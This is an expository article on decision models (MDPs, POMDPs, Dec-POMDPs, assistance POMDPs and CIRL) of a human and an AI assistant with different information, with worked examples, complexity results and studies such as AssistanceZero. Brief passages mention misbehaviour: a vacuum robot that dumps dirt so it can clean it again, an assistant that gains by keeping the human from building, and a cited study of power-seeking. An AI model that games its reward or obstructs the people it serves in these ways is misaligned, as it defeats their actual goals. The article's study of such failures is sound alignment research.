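# Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, Dec-POMDPs and MDPs as models of a human and an AI with different information

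## Decision models for one agent and for two

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) games, partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs) and decentralised POMDPs (Dec-POMDPs) are mathematical models of decisions made over several steps under uncertainty. Researchers in artificial intelligence use them to describe, among other things, a person and an AI assistant who pursue the same goal but know different things. In the standard case, the person knows what she wants and the assistant has to work it out, mostly by watching what she does. All of these models extend the Markov decision process (MDP), in which a single decision-maker sees everything that matters. They differ in how many decision-makers there are and what each can observe. These differences affect what counts as good behaviour and how much computation it takes to find it.

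The MDP grew out of operations research in the 1950s, and the version with a partly hidden state followed in the 1960s. The models with several decision-makers also have roots in economics. In *A Concise Introduction to Decentralized POMDPs*, Oliehoek and Amato (2016) trace them to work by Jacob Marschak (1955) and Roy Radner (1962) on teams whose members share a goal and each make a single decision.

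### The tea-and-coffee game

A small example illustrates the differences. A person wants a hot drink, tea with probability 0.6 and coffee with probability 0.4. She moves first and fetches either a cup or a tea strainer. The cup is worth 2 whichever drink she wants. The strainer is worth 1 if she wants tea and 0 if she wants coffee. The assistant sees which object she fetched and then brews one drink, worth 4 if it is the one she wants and 0 otherwise. They share the total, so they have no conflict of interest.

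The reward parameter, θ, represents what she wants. Its value is either "tea" or "coffee", and it determines how many points each action earns. She knows θ, but the assistant knows only the probability of each value. Fetching the strainer never earns more points in itself than fetching the other object, but a coffee drinker has no use for the strainer, so an observer who sees her pick it up might infer that she wants tea.

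### One decision-maker who sees everything

An MDP has five ingredients: a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function $T(s' \mid s,a)$ that gives the probability of landing in state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function $R(s,a)$, and a horizon $h$, the number of steps. The word "Markov" means that the next state depends on the present state and action alone, and not on the route that led there. The decision-maker sees the state at every step and knows the reward function. A policy is a rule that picks an action for each state and time, and the value of a policy is the total reward it earns on average:

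$$V(\pi) = E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{h-1} R(s_t, a_t)\right].$$

Finding the best policy is a matter of working backwards. At the last step the decision-maker takes whatever action pays most in each state. One step earlier it takes the action with the best sum of immediate reward and expected value of what follows, which is now a known number:

$$V_t(s) = \max_a \left[ R(s,a) + \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{t+1}(s') \right], \qquad V_h(s) = 0.$$

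Suppose the assistant in the tea-and-coffee game knows θ. Both players then have the same information, so a single planner could choose both moves and the game is an MDP. At the last step the assistant brews the drink the human wants, for a reward of 4, whatever she has fetched. At the first step the human can therefore choose the object with the higher immediate reward. This is the cup, which gives 2, while the alternative gives 1 if she wants tea and 0 if she wants coffee. The total is 2 + 4 = 6 for either drink, so the game is worth 6.

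That figure is also an upper bound on the value of every version in which the assistant knows less, since the players could always ignore the extra information. Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis (2011) prove the general result in *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* that a value computed as if the agents could see the state is never below what they can achieve without seeing it.

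### One decision-maker who sees only signals

A POMDP adds to the MDP a set of observations $\Omega$ and an observation function $O(o \mid a,s')$, which gives the probability of observing $o$ after action $a$ has led to state $s'$. It also needs a starting distribution $b_0$ over states. The decision-maker sees observations instead of the state, and in principle its choice at each step could depend on all the observations so far.

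Luckily it doesn't have to keep the whole stream. It can keep a belief, a probability distribution $b$ over the states, and update it by Bayes' rule. In the form that Bernstein, Amato and colleagues (2014) give in *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, the belief after action $a$ and observation $o$ is

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(o \mid a,s') \sum_{s} T(s' \mid s,a)\, b(s)}{P(o \mid b,a)}.$$

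The sum in the numerator gives the probability of each new state before accounting for the observation. The factor in front of it gives more weight to states that make the observation likely, and the denominator rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to one. Karl Johan Åström showed in 1965 that the belief contains everything in the history that is relevant to the decision. A POMDP is therefore an MDP whose states are beliefs. However, there are infinitely many beliefs, even when the world has only two states.

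In a standard test problem, a tiger is behind the left or right door with probability 0.5 each, and listening gives the correct side 85% of the time. After one growl from the left, the agent updates its belief in "left" to 0.85. A second growl from the left raises it to 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²), about 0.97. If the second growl comes from the right instead, the belief returns to 0.5.

The decision-maker in a POMDP knows the reward function $R$ but may not know which state it is in, and so which of the function's values applies. A POMDP can therefore model an assistant that is unsure of a person's preferences θ by making θ a part of the state that the assistant cannot see. The reward function is then a fixed, known table ("if she wants tea, tea is worth 4"), and uncertainty about her preferences becomes uncertainty about the state. In the tea-and-coffee game, the assistant starts with a belief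 of 0.6 that the person wants tea.

A POMDP has only one decision-maker. If that is the assistant, the transition and observation functions have to include the person's behaviour as a fixed rule, like the rest of the environment.

### Inferring a reward from behaviour

When the hidden part of the state is what a person wants, her behaviour is the evidence about it. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) as the problem of inferring an agent's reward function from its policy or observed behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead starts with a reward and finds a behaviour. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) also distinguishes IRL from copying, which reproduces the demonstrated actions. IRL looks for the objective behind those actions, which can then guide action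 in situations the demonstrator never encountered. However, many rewards fit the same behaviour. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) points out that a constant reward makes every policy optimal, including the observed one, and that rescaling a reward doesn't change the behaviour. Even apart from those cases, the same course of action may be best under two quite different rewards. In the solution to the tea-and-coffee game above, for example, the person fetches the cup whichever drink she wants, so seeing the cup tells an observer nothing about her preference. Bayesian IRL, one of the methods described in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), handles this ambiguity by returning a probability distribution over candidate rewards, which is a belief about θ. The learner in all these methods only observes,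 whereas in the CIRL game it is a second player that acts while it is still learning.

### Two decision-makers with separate observations

A Dec-POMDP has two or more decision-makers that share one reward. With two players, it consists of a set of states $S$, an action set for each player ($A_1$ and $A_2$), a transition function and a reward function that both depend on the pair of actions, an observation set for each player ($\Omega_1$ and $\Omega_2$), an observation function giving the probability of each pair of observations, a horizon $h$ and a starting distribution $b_0$. At every step, each player receives its own observation and chooses its own action. It sees the other player's observation or action only if the observation function includes that information in its own observation.

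The tea-and-coffee game fits this model. The state includes θ and the object she fetched. She observes θ, and the assistant observes the object. The general model also allows the assistant to know something about the kitchen that she doesn't, and it allows facts that neither of them can see.

Both players know the reward function, but in the usual formulation neither observes the rewards as they come in. Oliehoek and colleagues explain that a reward can reveal something about the state, and everything an agent learns should appear among its observations. In the game above, if the assistant saw the points for the strainer, it could tell from a 1 or a 0 whether she wanted tea.

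The main difficulty a second agent adds is that the agents no longer have a single belief on which to base their actions. Suppose two listeners stand in front of the tiger's doors, each hearing correctly 85% of the time and unable to communicate. One hears a growl from the left and, on that evidence alone, believes "left" with probability 0.85. Their pooled belief in "left" would be 0.97 if the other also heard "left" and 0.5 if the other heard "right". The first listener can work out that the other heard the same thing with probability 0.745 (both correct, 0.7225, or both wrong, 0.0225), but it can't tell whether they heard the same thing, so neither listener can compute the pooled belief. A belief about the doors also isn't enough to act on, because a good choice depends on what the partner is about to do, which depends on what the partner heard and what it expects the first listener to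 do. Attempts to give each agent an explicit model of the other run into a regress of beliefs about beliefs.

The modeller can let the players talk by including speech among their actions. Oliehoek and colleagues report a result of Pynadath and Tambe (2002) that when communication is instantaneous and carries no penalty, sharing every observation is optimal. If the person could say "coffee" without penalty, the assistant would know θ and the game's value would be 6 again. The Dec-POMDP is useful when communication is slow, penalised or incomplete, and a person's instructions to a machine are usually at least one of those.

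### Policy pairs, best responses and equilibria

In a Dec-POMDP, each player's policy maps the history of that player's own observations to an action. A policy pair consists of one policy for the human and one for the assistant. Its value is the expected total of the shared reward when both players follow it, and a pair is optimal if no other pair has a higher value. Oliehoek and colleagues prove that every Dec-POMDP has a deterministic optimal pair, so the players don't need to randomise.

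The standard assumption is that a planner who knows the whole model computes a policy for each player in advance. The players then act separately, each knowing both policies and its own history. This assumption is natural for two robots built by the same team, but it is strong when one player is a person, because nobody has given that person a policy.

A best response is the policy that does best against a fixed policy of the other player. Computing one is a single-agent problem because, once player 1's policy is fixed, player 2 faces an ordinary POMDP. Its hidden state consists of the original state and player 1's observations so far, because those observations determine what player 1 will do next. *Solving infinite-horizon Dec-POMDPs using Finite State Controllers within JESP* (You et al., 2021) extends this construction to problems with no last step by giving the fixed player a policy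 with finite memory.

A policy pair is a Nash equilibrium when each policy is a best response to the other, so that neither player can gain by changing its policy alone. An optimal pair is always an equilibrium. The players share the reward, so if one could gain by switching policies, the new pair would have a higher value than the optimal pair, which is impossible.

A pair of policies can be an equilibrium without being optimal. Suppose two people want to meet but can't call each other. Meeting at the station is worth 2, meeting at the library is worth 1, and missing each other is worth 0. If both plan to go to the library, neither gains by switching alone, because they would then miss each other. Meeting at the library is therefore an equilibrium, though it is worth half as much as meeting at the station. If the two places are worth the same, there are two optimal pairs, and the players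 still need some way of choosing the same one.

The obvious way to search for a good pair of policies is to alternate between the players, fixing one player's policy and computing the other's best response. Nair and colleagues introduced this method in 2003 as Joint Equilibrium-based Search for Policies (JESP). Each round either raises the shared value or leaves it unchanged, so the search converges to an equilibrium, but that equilibrium may be the library.

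### How hard the models are to solve

Complexity theorists sort problems by how the resources needed to solve them grow with input size. They work with yes-or-no questions, in this case whether some policy (or policy pair) reaches an expected reward of at least $K$. A problem is complete for a class when it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. For finite horizons, the three models fall into three different classes.

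Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) showed in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* that solving an MDP is complete for P, the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that doubling the size of the problem multiplies the running time by some fixed factor. The backward calculation above solves an MDP in polynomial time.

The same paper showed that the version with partly observed states, the POMDP, is complete for PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory but possibly a very long time. The POMDP is in PSPACE roughly because the best action after one history of signals doesn't depend on what the agent would have done after a different history. A program can therefore take the histories one at a time and reuse the same memory, though there are exponentially many of them. The conclusion that POMDPs can't be solved in polynomial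 time depends on PSPACE being larger than P, which is very widely believed but hasn't been proved.

Bernstein, Givan and colleagues proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2002) that solving a Dec-POMDP with two agents is NEXP-complete, provided the horizon is shorter than the number of states. NEXP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. It is known to be larger than P, so no polynomial-time algorithm for Dec-POMDPs exists. Most theorists expect that NEXP is also larger than EXP, the class of problems a computer can solve in exponential time. If so, the worst cases take more than exponential time to solve.

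Their proof shows why the problem is hard. It starts from a puzzle in which a square grid must be filled with tiles so that neighbouring tiles match. The grid's size is written in binary, so a short description can specify an enormous grid. The proof turns this puzzle into a game in which two agents each privately receive one location and must name the tile that belongs there. The agents are certain to avoid a penalty only if their answers always fit together, and since neither knows which location the other received, both must answer from one complete tiling agreed on beforehand. Each agent's best answer for its own location depends on what the other would answer for every location the other might have received, so the answers can't be worked out one history at a time, as they can in a POMDP.

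Bernstein and colleagues also proved that the problem remains just as hard even when the two agents' observations together always determine the state.

The number of deterministic policies can grow doubly exponentially with the number of steps $h$. For an agent with two actions and two possible observations, a policy must specify an action at the start, after each of the two possible observations, after each of the four possible sequences of two observations, and so on. This makes $2^h - 1$ choice points over $h$ steps. With two actions available at each, there are $2^{2^h - 1}$ deterministic policies.

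| Horizon | Choice points per agent | Policies per agent | Policy pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 8 | 64 |
| 3 | 7 | 128 | 16,384 |
| 4 | 15 | 32,768 | 1,073,741,824 |
| 5 | 31 | 2,147,483,648 | about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ |

When two agents each have two actions and two observations, there are about a billion pairs of policies at horizon 4. The number of policies alone doesn't distinguish a Dec-POMDP from a POMDP, since a single agent with the same options and horizon also has 32,768. The models differ because a solver can use the single agent's belief to avoid listing all its policies.

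The alternating search is a practical way to avoid the table, but it does not guarantee an optimal pair of policies. *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (2026) has each agent act on a compact internal state instead of its full history, and its memory use grows only linearly with the horizon. However, the best policy may need to remember more than the compact state can hold.

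These are worst-case results, and particular problems can be far easier. In the tea-and-coffee game she has four deterministic policies (an object for each drink she might want) and the assistant has four (a drink for each object it might see), so there are only sixteen pairs to check. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, identify classes of decentralised problems whose difficulty ranges from NEXP down to P, depending on what the agents can observe and how they affect one another. The CIRL game is one such special case. Its two players share everything except the human's knowledge of θ, and the game reduces to a POMDP.

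## The view that the human can be treated as part of the environment

A more direct way to reduce two decision-makers to one is to take the person's behaviour as given and plan only for the assistant. The argument for this is that an engineer chooses only the assistant's policy. The people who will use the assistant already have their habits, so the engineer needs a policy that does well with people as they are. Such a policy is a best response to their behaviour, and finding it means solving a POMDP.

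Treating the human as part of the environment also makes the problem easier, because it replaces a Dec-POMDP with a POMDP, for which many approximate methods exist.

### Hidden goals

Alan Fern and colleagues set out an early version of the idea, the hidden-goal MDP, in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (2014). A person and an assistant take turns acting in a world that both can see. The person's goal is the only part of the state that the assistant can't observe. For each goal, a known policy gives the probability of each action she might take in each situation. The assistant can therefore treat her actions as partly predictable changes in the environment, though these changes also carry information about her goal. One of the test cases was a computer desktop, where a person clicks through folders to reach the one she wants and the assistant tries to save her some of the clicks.

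The problem can be hard even when only the goal is hidden. Fern and colleagues proved that choosing the assistant's best action is PSPACE-complete even when every action has a deterministic outcome. They also found a narrower class of problems in which a short-sighted rule does nearly as well as an assistant that knows the goal from the start.

The later paper *NOPA* (2023), on helpers in a simulated home, also divides the state into a world state $s$ that both agents see and a goal $g$ that the helper must infer from the main agent's past states and actions. The helper's expected reward is the probability that the present state satisfies the goal, given that history, minus a penalty for the effort of its own action. The helper therefore needs better evidence about the goal to justify an action that takes more effort.

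The hidden part of the state can also include more than the human's goal. In the "assistive-POMDP" of *More Than Irrational* (2025), the assistant estimates the user's beliefs and cognitive limits, such as how much she can remember, and uses these estimates to decide when and how to step in. The single-agent view can therefore accommodate people who don't pursue their goals perfectly rationally, because the human's policy can include forgetfulness, bias and habit, provided somebody can describe them.

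### From an assistance game to an assistance POMDP

In an assistance game, a human and an assistant share a reward $R(s,a^H,a^R;\theta)$, which depends on the world state $s$, the human's action $a^H$, the assistant's action $a^R$ and a parameter θ that only the human knows. Both players see the state and each other's actions, and the transition function $T(s' \mid s,a^H,a^R)$ gives the probability of each next state. The human's policy $\pi_H(a^H \mid s,\theta)$ gives the probability of each of her actions. Rohin Shah and colleagues showed in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020) that once this policy is fixed, the assistant faces an ordinary POMDP. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues call it an assistance POMDP in *AssistanceZero* (2025).

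The state consists of the world state, the human's latest action and θ. The value of θ never changes. The only action left to choose is the assistant's. The transition function combines the human's policy with the physics of the game:

$$P(s', a^H, \theta \mid s, \theta, a^R) = \pi_H(a^H \mid s,\theta)\; T(s' \mid s,a^H,a^R).$$

The observation is the new world state together with what the human just did, which is everything in the state except θ. The reward averages over what she might do:

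$$R'(s,\theta,a^R) = \sum_{a^H} \pi_H(a^H \mid s,\theta)\, R(s,a^H,a^R;\theta).$$

Any policy for the assistant produces the same sequences of events, with the same probabilities, in the POMDP as in the game, so it earns the same expected total reward in both. The best policy in the POMDP is therefore a best response to $\pi_H$ in the game.

The belief update becomes simpler too. The transition factor $T$ is the same for every value of θ, so it cancels out of Bayes' rule and leaves

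$$b'(\theta) = \frac{\pi_H(a^H \mid s,\theta)\; b(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} \pi_H(a^H \mid s,\theta')\; b(\theta')}.$$

The assistant learns about what the person wants only through her policy, $\pi_H$. If she would take some action with the same probability whatever she wanted, the assistant learns nothing about what she wants from seeing that action.

A human is "fixed" here if her rule for choosing actions doesn't change. The world state includes what the assistant has done so far, so a fixed human can still answer a question, undo a mistake or speed up when help arrives. If her reactions depend on parts of the past that the world state doesn't record, the modeller adds those parts to the state.

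### The tea-and-coffee game with a literal human

A literal human acts as if she were alone. In the tea-and-coffee game she compares the 2 points for the cup with the 1 or 0 for the strainer and fetches the cup, whichever drink she wants. The assistant starts with a belief of 0.6 in tea, and after seeing the cup its belief is

$$b'(\text{tea}) = \frac{1 \times 0.6}{1 \times 0.6 + 1 \times 0.4} = 0.6.$$

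Brewing tea scores 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 on average and brewing coffee scores 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, so the assistant brews tea. With the 2 points for the cup, the value is 4.4. The value of the same game was 6 when the assistant knew θ, so not knowing θ lowers it by 1.6.

Real people are less consistent, and they are often modeled as Boltzmann-rational, meaning that the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its reward. A Boltzmann-rational person fetches the strainer about 27% of the time when she wants tea and 12% of the time when she wants coffee. Seeing a strainer raises the assistant's belief that she wants tea to 0.77, and seeing a cup lowers it to 0.55. Tea is still the better guess in both cases, so this information adds no points. The total falls to about 4.14 because she sometimes fetches the less useful object.

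Now let the assistant ask which drink she wants, at a price of $c$ points, and suppose she answers truthfully. Her answer is one more entry in the fixed policy. Asking leads to 6 − $c$ with the literal human and not asking leads to 4.4, so the best policy asks whenever the question costs less than 1.6. If the assistant had started out 95% sure of tea, the limit would be 0.2. Nobody has to write a rule about when to ask questions, since the solution of the POMDP already contains one. (An approximation called QMDP, which scores each action as though the assistant will learn θ straight afterwards, never pays for an answer.)

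### Learning the reward first, or acting while still learning

The obvious alternative is to first work out what the person wants and then optimise for it. *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper 7 years later*, a researcher's retrospective, describes a naive plan of this kind that people in AI alignment used to discuss, which was to run inverse reinforcement learning on a huge record of human behaviour, such as the internet, to recover a reward function, and then train an AI to maximise it. The post presents CIRL as an attempt to address some of that plan's problems.

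Shah and colleagues compared the two-stage approach, which they call reward learning, with the single-policy approach, which they call assistance. Reward learning is a special case of assistance, because any problem in which a learner asks a person questions and then acts on the answers has an equivalent assistance POMDP in which all communication comes before any other action. Removing that restriction only adds options, so in principle the assistant can't do worse.

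The paper's examples show where the extra options help. In one, a robot has to bake a pie for someone who isn't around to say which filling she likes. A two-stage robot must learn the reward before it can start. An assistance policy makes the dough, which every pie needs, and asks about the filling when she comes back. It can also wait to ask a question until the answer matters, for instance asking how she wants wormy apples thrown away only after it has found one. It learns from her actions in the kitchen as well as from her answers. Each example is a small simulated kitchen built to display one behaviour, with a human whose policy the robot knows. The examples show that the behaviours follow from the model, but they don't measure how large the benefit would be with a real person.

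Part of the pie example has a more general form. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) uses the formalism of Shah and colleagues to study an assistant that learns the true reward function after a delay and can learn nothing about it before then. The best policy during the delay balances the reward the assistant expects under its current uncertainty against its ability to pursue a range of reward functions later. In the pie example, making the dough leaves the assistant well placed to pursue many of them.

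### AssistanceZero

Until recently, studies of assistance games mostly used small two-dimensional grids with about ten possible goals or fewer, so a sceptic could reply that all of this works only in toy problems. Laidlaw and colleagues made a simplified version of Minecraft, a video game in which players build things out of blocks, where a human builds a house and an assistant helps. The building site is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations, each either empty or holding one of nine kinds of block. θ is the finished house, taken from a collection of houses that people had built in an earlier study. The human sees a plan of it and the assistant doesn't. There are more than $10^{400}$ possible goals and over 20,000 possible actions, though only a few of those actions are available at any moment. Each correct placement or removal of a block gives both players +1, and each incorrect one gives both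 −1.

They first fixed the human's policy. For the main comparison of algorithms, they used a neural network trained to imitate recordings of real players, and the assistant had to find a best response to that policy on houses it hadn't seen before.

They began with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method that tries actions and makes those followed by more reward more likely, without building a model of the environment. PPO had no trouble building a house when it was given the plan. When the plan was hidden, the assistant was essentially no help, and the simulated human took 203 actions with it and 200 alone.

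The scoring rule helps explain why. If the assistant places a block that is right with probability $p$, its expected reward is $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$, which is negative when $p$ is below one half. An untrained assistant is nearly always guessing, so it mostly learns early on that building loses points, and it stops building. It then has little chance to learn that watching the human would improve its guesses. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that the reward signal is also very noisy, because the shared reward depends on the human's moves too and a sensible guess is sometimes wrong. They tried crediting the assistant only with the reward from its own actions and adding an extra training signal for correct blocks. With both changes, the human took 191 actions. They note that the first change could be dangerous, since an assistant that earns points only for its own blocks has an incentive to keep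 the human from placing any.

AssistanceZero separates guessing the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess and Go by combining a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search, a method that looks ahead by simulating many possible sequences of moves. A search of that kind has to know what reward each move brings and what situation follows it. In an assistance POMDP the assistant knows neither, since the reward depends on θ and the next situation depends on what the human does. So AssistanceZero's network has four outputs:

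- a probability for each action the assistant might take,
- an estimate of the total reward still to come,
- a prediction of θ, in the form of a probability for each kind of block at each location,
- a prediction of the human's next action.

The first two outputs come from AlphaZero. The last two are additions that the search uses when it tries out a move, drawing a likely human action from the fourth and computing the expected reward from the third. The network then learns to match the moves the search favored, the rewards that followed, the true house and the human's actual moves.

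The third output is the assistant's belief. No computer could store a probability for each of $10^{400}$ houses, so the network outputs only ten numbers for each of 1,100 locations. These numbers leave out any link between locations, such as the fact that two walls usually have the same height. The omission does no harm when computing the reward of the next block, because that reward depends only on the location where the block goes. The network also predicts again from the whole history after every step, so the links can still influence its predictions. When Laidlaw and colleagues removed the network's memory, the share of the house that the assistant built fell from 25% to about zero, as expected if the problem requires a belief.

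| Simulated human | Assistant | Human actions | House completed | Built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | none | 200 | 70.8% | – |
| Imitation only | best PPO version | 191 | 74.1% | 7.2% |
| Imitation only | AssistanceZero | 158 | 79.8% | 27.0% |
| Imitation and search | none | 245 | 90.0% | – |
| Imitation and search | trained to copy a human assistant | 241 | 90.4% | 2.9% |
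| Imitation and search | AssistanceZero | 179 | 92.6% | 26.0% |

The imitation-only human model needed 200 actions alone and 158 with AssistanceZero's help, and the pair finished more of the house. Turning off search after training made no difference, so the advantage doesn't come from extra computation when the assistant acts.

The lower half of the table uses a better simulated human. The recordings cover 18 sessions with five people, half of the sessions played alone and half with an experienced player helping. A network that only imitated these people predicted their moves well but built too slowly. After ten minutes it had finished 41% of a house, while real people had finished 80%. Simulated humans trained purely to maximise reward built too quickly, finishing 99% or more in the same time. The best compromise was piKL, an existing method that runs a search but keeps it close to what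 the imitation network would do, which reached 75%. The choice of simulated human matters because an assistant is a best response only to the human it trained with. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019), assistants that ignored that the person was still learning what she liked could leave her worse off than having no assistant.

Laidlaw and colleagues then tested AssistanceZero, the assistant that had trained with the piKL human, with 16 real people. Each participant built one house five times. The first time was for practice. The other four, in varying order, were alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to copy a human helper, and with an expert human helper. The participants didn't know which helper was which. They used significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 on average on a five-point scale, compared with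 1.7 for the copying assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. After they had broken one or two wrong blocks, AssistanceZero would break the others, which impressed them.

The size of the saving is uncertain because the study had 16 participants, and the test for it was one-sided. The gap in ratings between the two trained assistants is much larger than the margins of error. The comparison also leaves out reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual last stage in training a chatbot, in which people judge a system's individual responses. Laidlaw and colleagues thought it would suit the game poorly because most single moves are steps to the left or right. Still, the result shows that assistance POMDPs can work beyond toy problems. The assistant trained entirely against a fixed model of a human, built from 18 recorded sessions, and was useful to people who had not taken part in those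 sessions.

### Clarifying a task with a language model

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that the same method could train language models, with chat messages as the actions and a description of the user's task as θ. Dai, He and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*, use the formalism to measure how well existing models find out what the user wants.

The hidden state in the POMDP contains the exact task, which stays fixed, and the user's "intent state", a record of which parts of the task she has made clear so far. The assistant sees only the conversation. On each turn it can write a message, such as a question, or commit to carrying out the task, which ends the episode. Another language model plays the user, starting with a vague request and becoming more specific as the conversation goes on. In one example the user says "I need something to keep him busy", and the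 exact task is to buy a particular toy excavator for children over three.

After each turn, the experimenters had the assistant rank 15 candidate tasks, one of them correct, in a separate thread to keep the candidates out of the conversation. They tested 14 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with reasoning turned off or set as low as possible. The tasks came from three existing benchmarks covering online shopping, professional work products and command-line tasks.

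After the vaguest kind of opening request, the models ranked the right task first at the moment they committed in an average of 22% of shopping conversations, 28% of professional ones and 32% of command-line ones. Random guessing would give 7%. The best single results were 54%, 40% and 61%, respectively. All 14 models scored between 81% and 88% on the same shopping tasks when given the full specification, so inability to do the work can't explain the shopping figure. In a human study in the same setting, people identified the task 48% of the time. Dai and colleagues report this as better than every model, but that can't be true of each benchmark separately, because the best command-line result was 61%.

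Much of the problem is when the models commit to an answer. GPT-5.4 did so after one or two turns on all three benchmarks, and its uncertainty about the shopping task, measured by the spread of its confidence over the 15 candidates, hardly changed during the conversation. The score is 1.5 times the normalised rank of the correct task (1 for first place, 0 for last), minus 0.02 for every turn. Moving the correct task up one place therefore adds 1.5/14, or about 0.11, which is enough to offset the deduction for five more turns. However, longer conversations don't guarantee a good result. The smallest Qwen3.5 model used six to eight turns and picked the right product only 16% of the time. Further training, first on examples and then by reinforcement learning, improved that model, but it still did worse than people.

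The tea-and-coffee assistant asked its question because it had solved the POMDP, but these language models have not solved theirs, and most were not trained to. The study shows that the single-agent model can turn the complaint that a chatbot guesses when it should ask into something precise and measurable.

### The price of a fixed human

The human in an assistance POMDP can react to what the assistant does, but her policy is fixed, so she can't adapt it to the fact that the assistant is trying to learn from her. This matters because the assistant's belief update depends on her entire policy as well as on the action she took, as *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out. In the tea-and-coffee game, the assistant learns nothing when the literal human fetches the cup, but only because she would have fetched it for either drink. If her policy were to fetch the strainer whenever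 she wanted tea, fetching the cup would mean that she wanted coffee. Someone who knew that the assistant was watching might well adopt that policy. A program that solves the assistance POMDP can't consider or recommend it, because the human's policy is part of the input.

The experiments above have the same limitation. Half of the Minecraft recordings show people working with a helper, so the simulated human reflects some adjustment to being helped, but by a human expert rather than by AssistanceZero. The 16 participants each built only one house with AssistanceZero, which left them little time to change their habits. Dai and colleagues' simulated users never learn that GPT-5.4 tends to commit after a turn or two. A real customer would probably notice this after a few wrong purchases and put more information into her first message.

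An engineer could respond by watching how people behave once they are used to the assistant, fitting a new human model and training again. This is the alternating search for policy pairs, with real people supplying one side, and it can get stuck in the same way. For example, a person who knows that the assistant brews tea whatever it sees has no reason to fetch anything but the cup. As long as she always fetches the cup, the assistant does no better by brewing anything else. Neither can gain by changing alone, so each further round gives 4.4 again. They would both do better if she used the strainer to signal tea and the assistant understood the signal.

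## The view that the human must be a player who can teach

A model's solution can include that signal only if the model solves for the person's policy as well as the assistant's. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues introduced such a model, the CIRL game, in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). In this game, the person is a second decision-maker. They meant it as a precise statement of the value alignment problem of how to get a machine to pursue what people want when people are bad at writing that down. One of their examples of a badly written objective is rewarding a vacuum robot for cleaning up dirt. The robot's best policy is then to repeatedly dump the dirt out and clean it up.

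### Two objections to inverse reinforcement learning

If people can't write the objective down, a machine could try to infer it from their behaviour by IRL and then maximise what it infers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had two objections to this. The first is that the machine would adopt the human's wants as its own. A robot that watches people in the morning and infers that they want coffee would then want coffee for itself, which is no use to them. They thought this was easy to fix by giving the robot a permanent objective of maximising the human's reward, so that learning about her preferences only makes it better at that.

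The other objection, which is harder to answer, is that IRL assumes the demonstrator does the task efficiently, as if nobody were watching. Efficient behaviour is often a poor lesson, and someone teaching a robot to make coffee would do better to explain the steps, show it where the spare supplies are, and perhaps show it what to do about a pot left on the hot plate. The robot should be able to ask what the button with the steam symbol does, and to try making a cup even if the result is undrinkable. Standard IRL includes none of this, because it assumes that the learner only watches a demonstrator who isn't trying to teach.

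The assistance POMDP already deals with much of this, since its assistant maximises the human's reward and can ask questions and experiment. But it doesn't model the human as a player who can choose to teach. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues name this as the key difference between their game and the hidden-goal MDP of Fern and colleagues. The hidden-goal MDP has the same hidden θ, but it makes the human part of the environment, so she has no incentive to teach.

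### The definition and its assumptions

A CIRL game is a tuple

$$M = \langle S, \{A^H, A^R\}, T, \{\Theta, R\}, P_0, \gamma \rangle.$$

The states $S$, the transition function $T$ and the shared reward $R$ are the same as in the assistance games above. $A^H$ and $A^R$ are the two players' sets of actions, $\Theta$ is the set of possible values of θ, and $P_0(s_0,\theta)$ is the probability of each combination of starting state and θ. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, so a reward $t$ steps into the game has weight $\gamma^t$.

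The game begins with a random draw of the starting state and θ from $P_0$. Only the human sees θ. At each step both players see the state, choose actions at the same time, and then see what the other chose. The human's policy can depend on θ and on the whole history of states and actions, while the assistant's can depend only on the history. That history doesn't include the rewards, so the assistant can't infer θ from them. Games with turns also fit the definition, because $T$ and $R$ don't have to depend on the waiting player's action.

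The model makes five assumptions:

- The players have identical rewards. The assistant has no interests of its own, so any conflict between what it does and what she wants comes from what it doesn't know. In the principal–agent problem in economics, by contrast, an employer has to design incentives for an employee who has her own desires.
- θ stays the same throughout the game, and only the human observes it. She knows exactly what she wants from the beginning and never changes her mind.
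- Both players know the prior $P_0$. The human needs it to work out what the assistant will conclude from her actions. In the reviews of the paper that NIPS (2016), the conference where it appeared, made public, one reviewer found this strange, since a person doesn't draw her preferences from a distribution, and suggested reading $P_0$ as the assistant's initial belief. On that reading she still has to know what the assistant believes.
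- Both players see the world state and each other's actions. θ is then the only private information in the game, which is what allows a CIRL game to reduce to a POMDP.
- The players can coordinate perfectly before the human learns θ, as if one planner had programmed them both. This isn't in the tuple. It comes in when the optimal policy pair counts as the solution.

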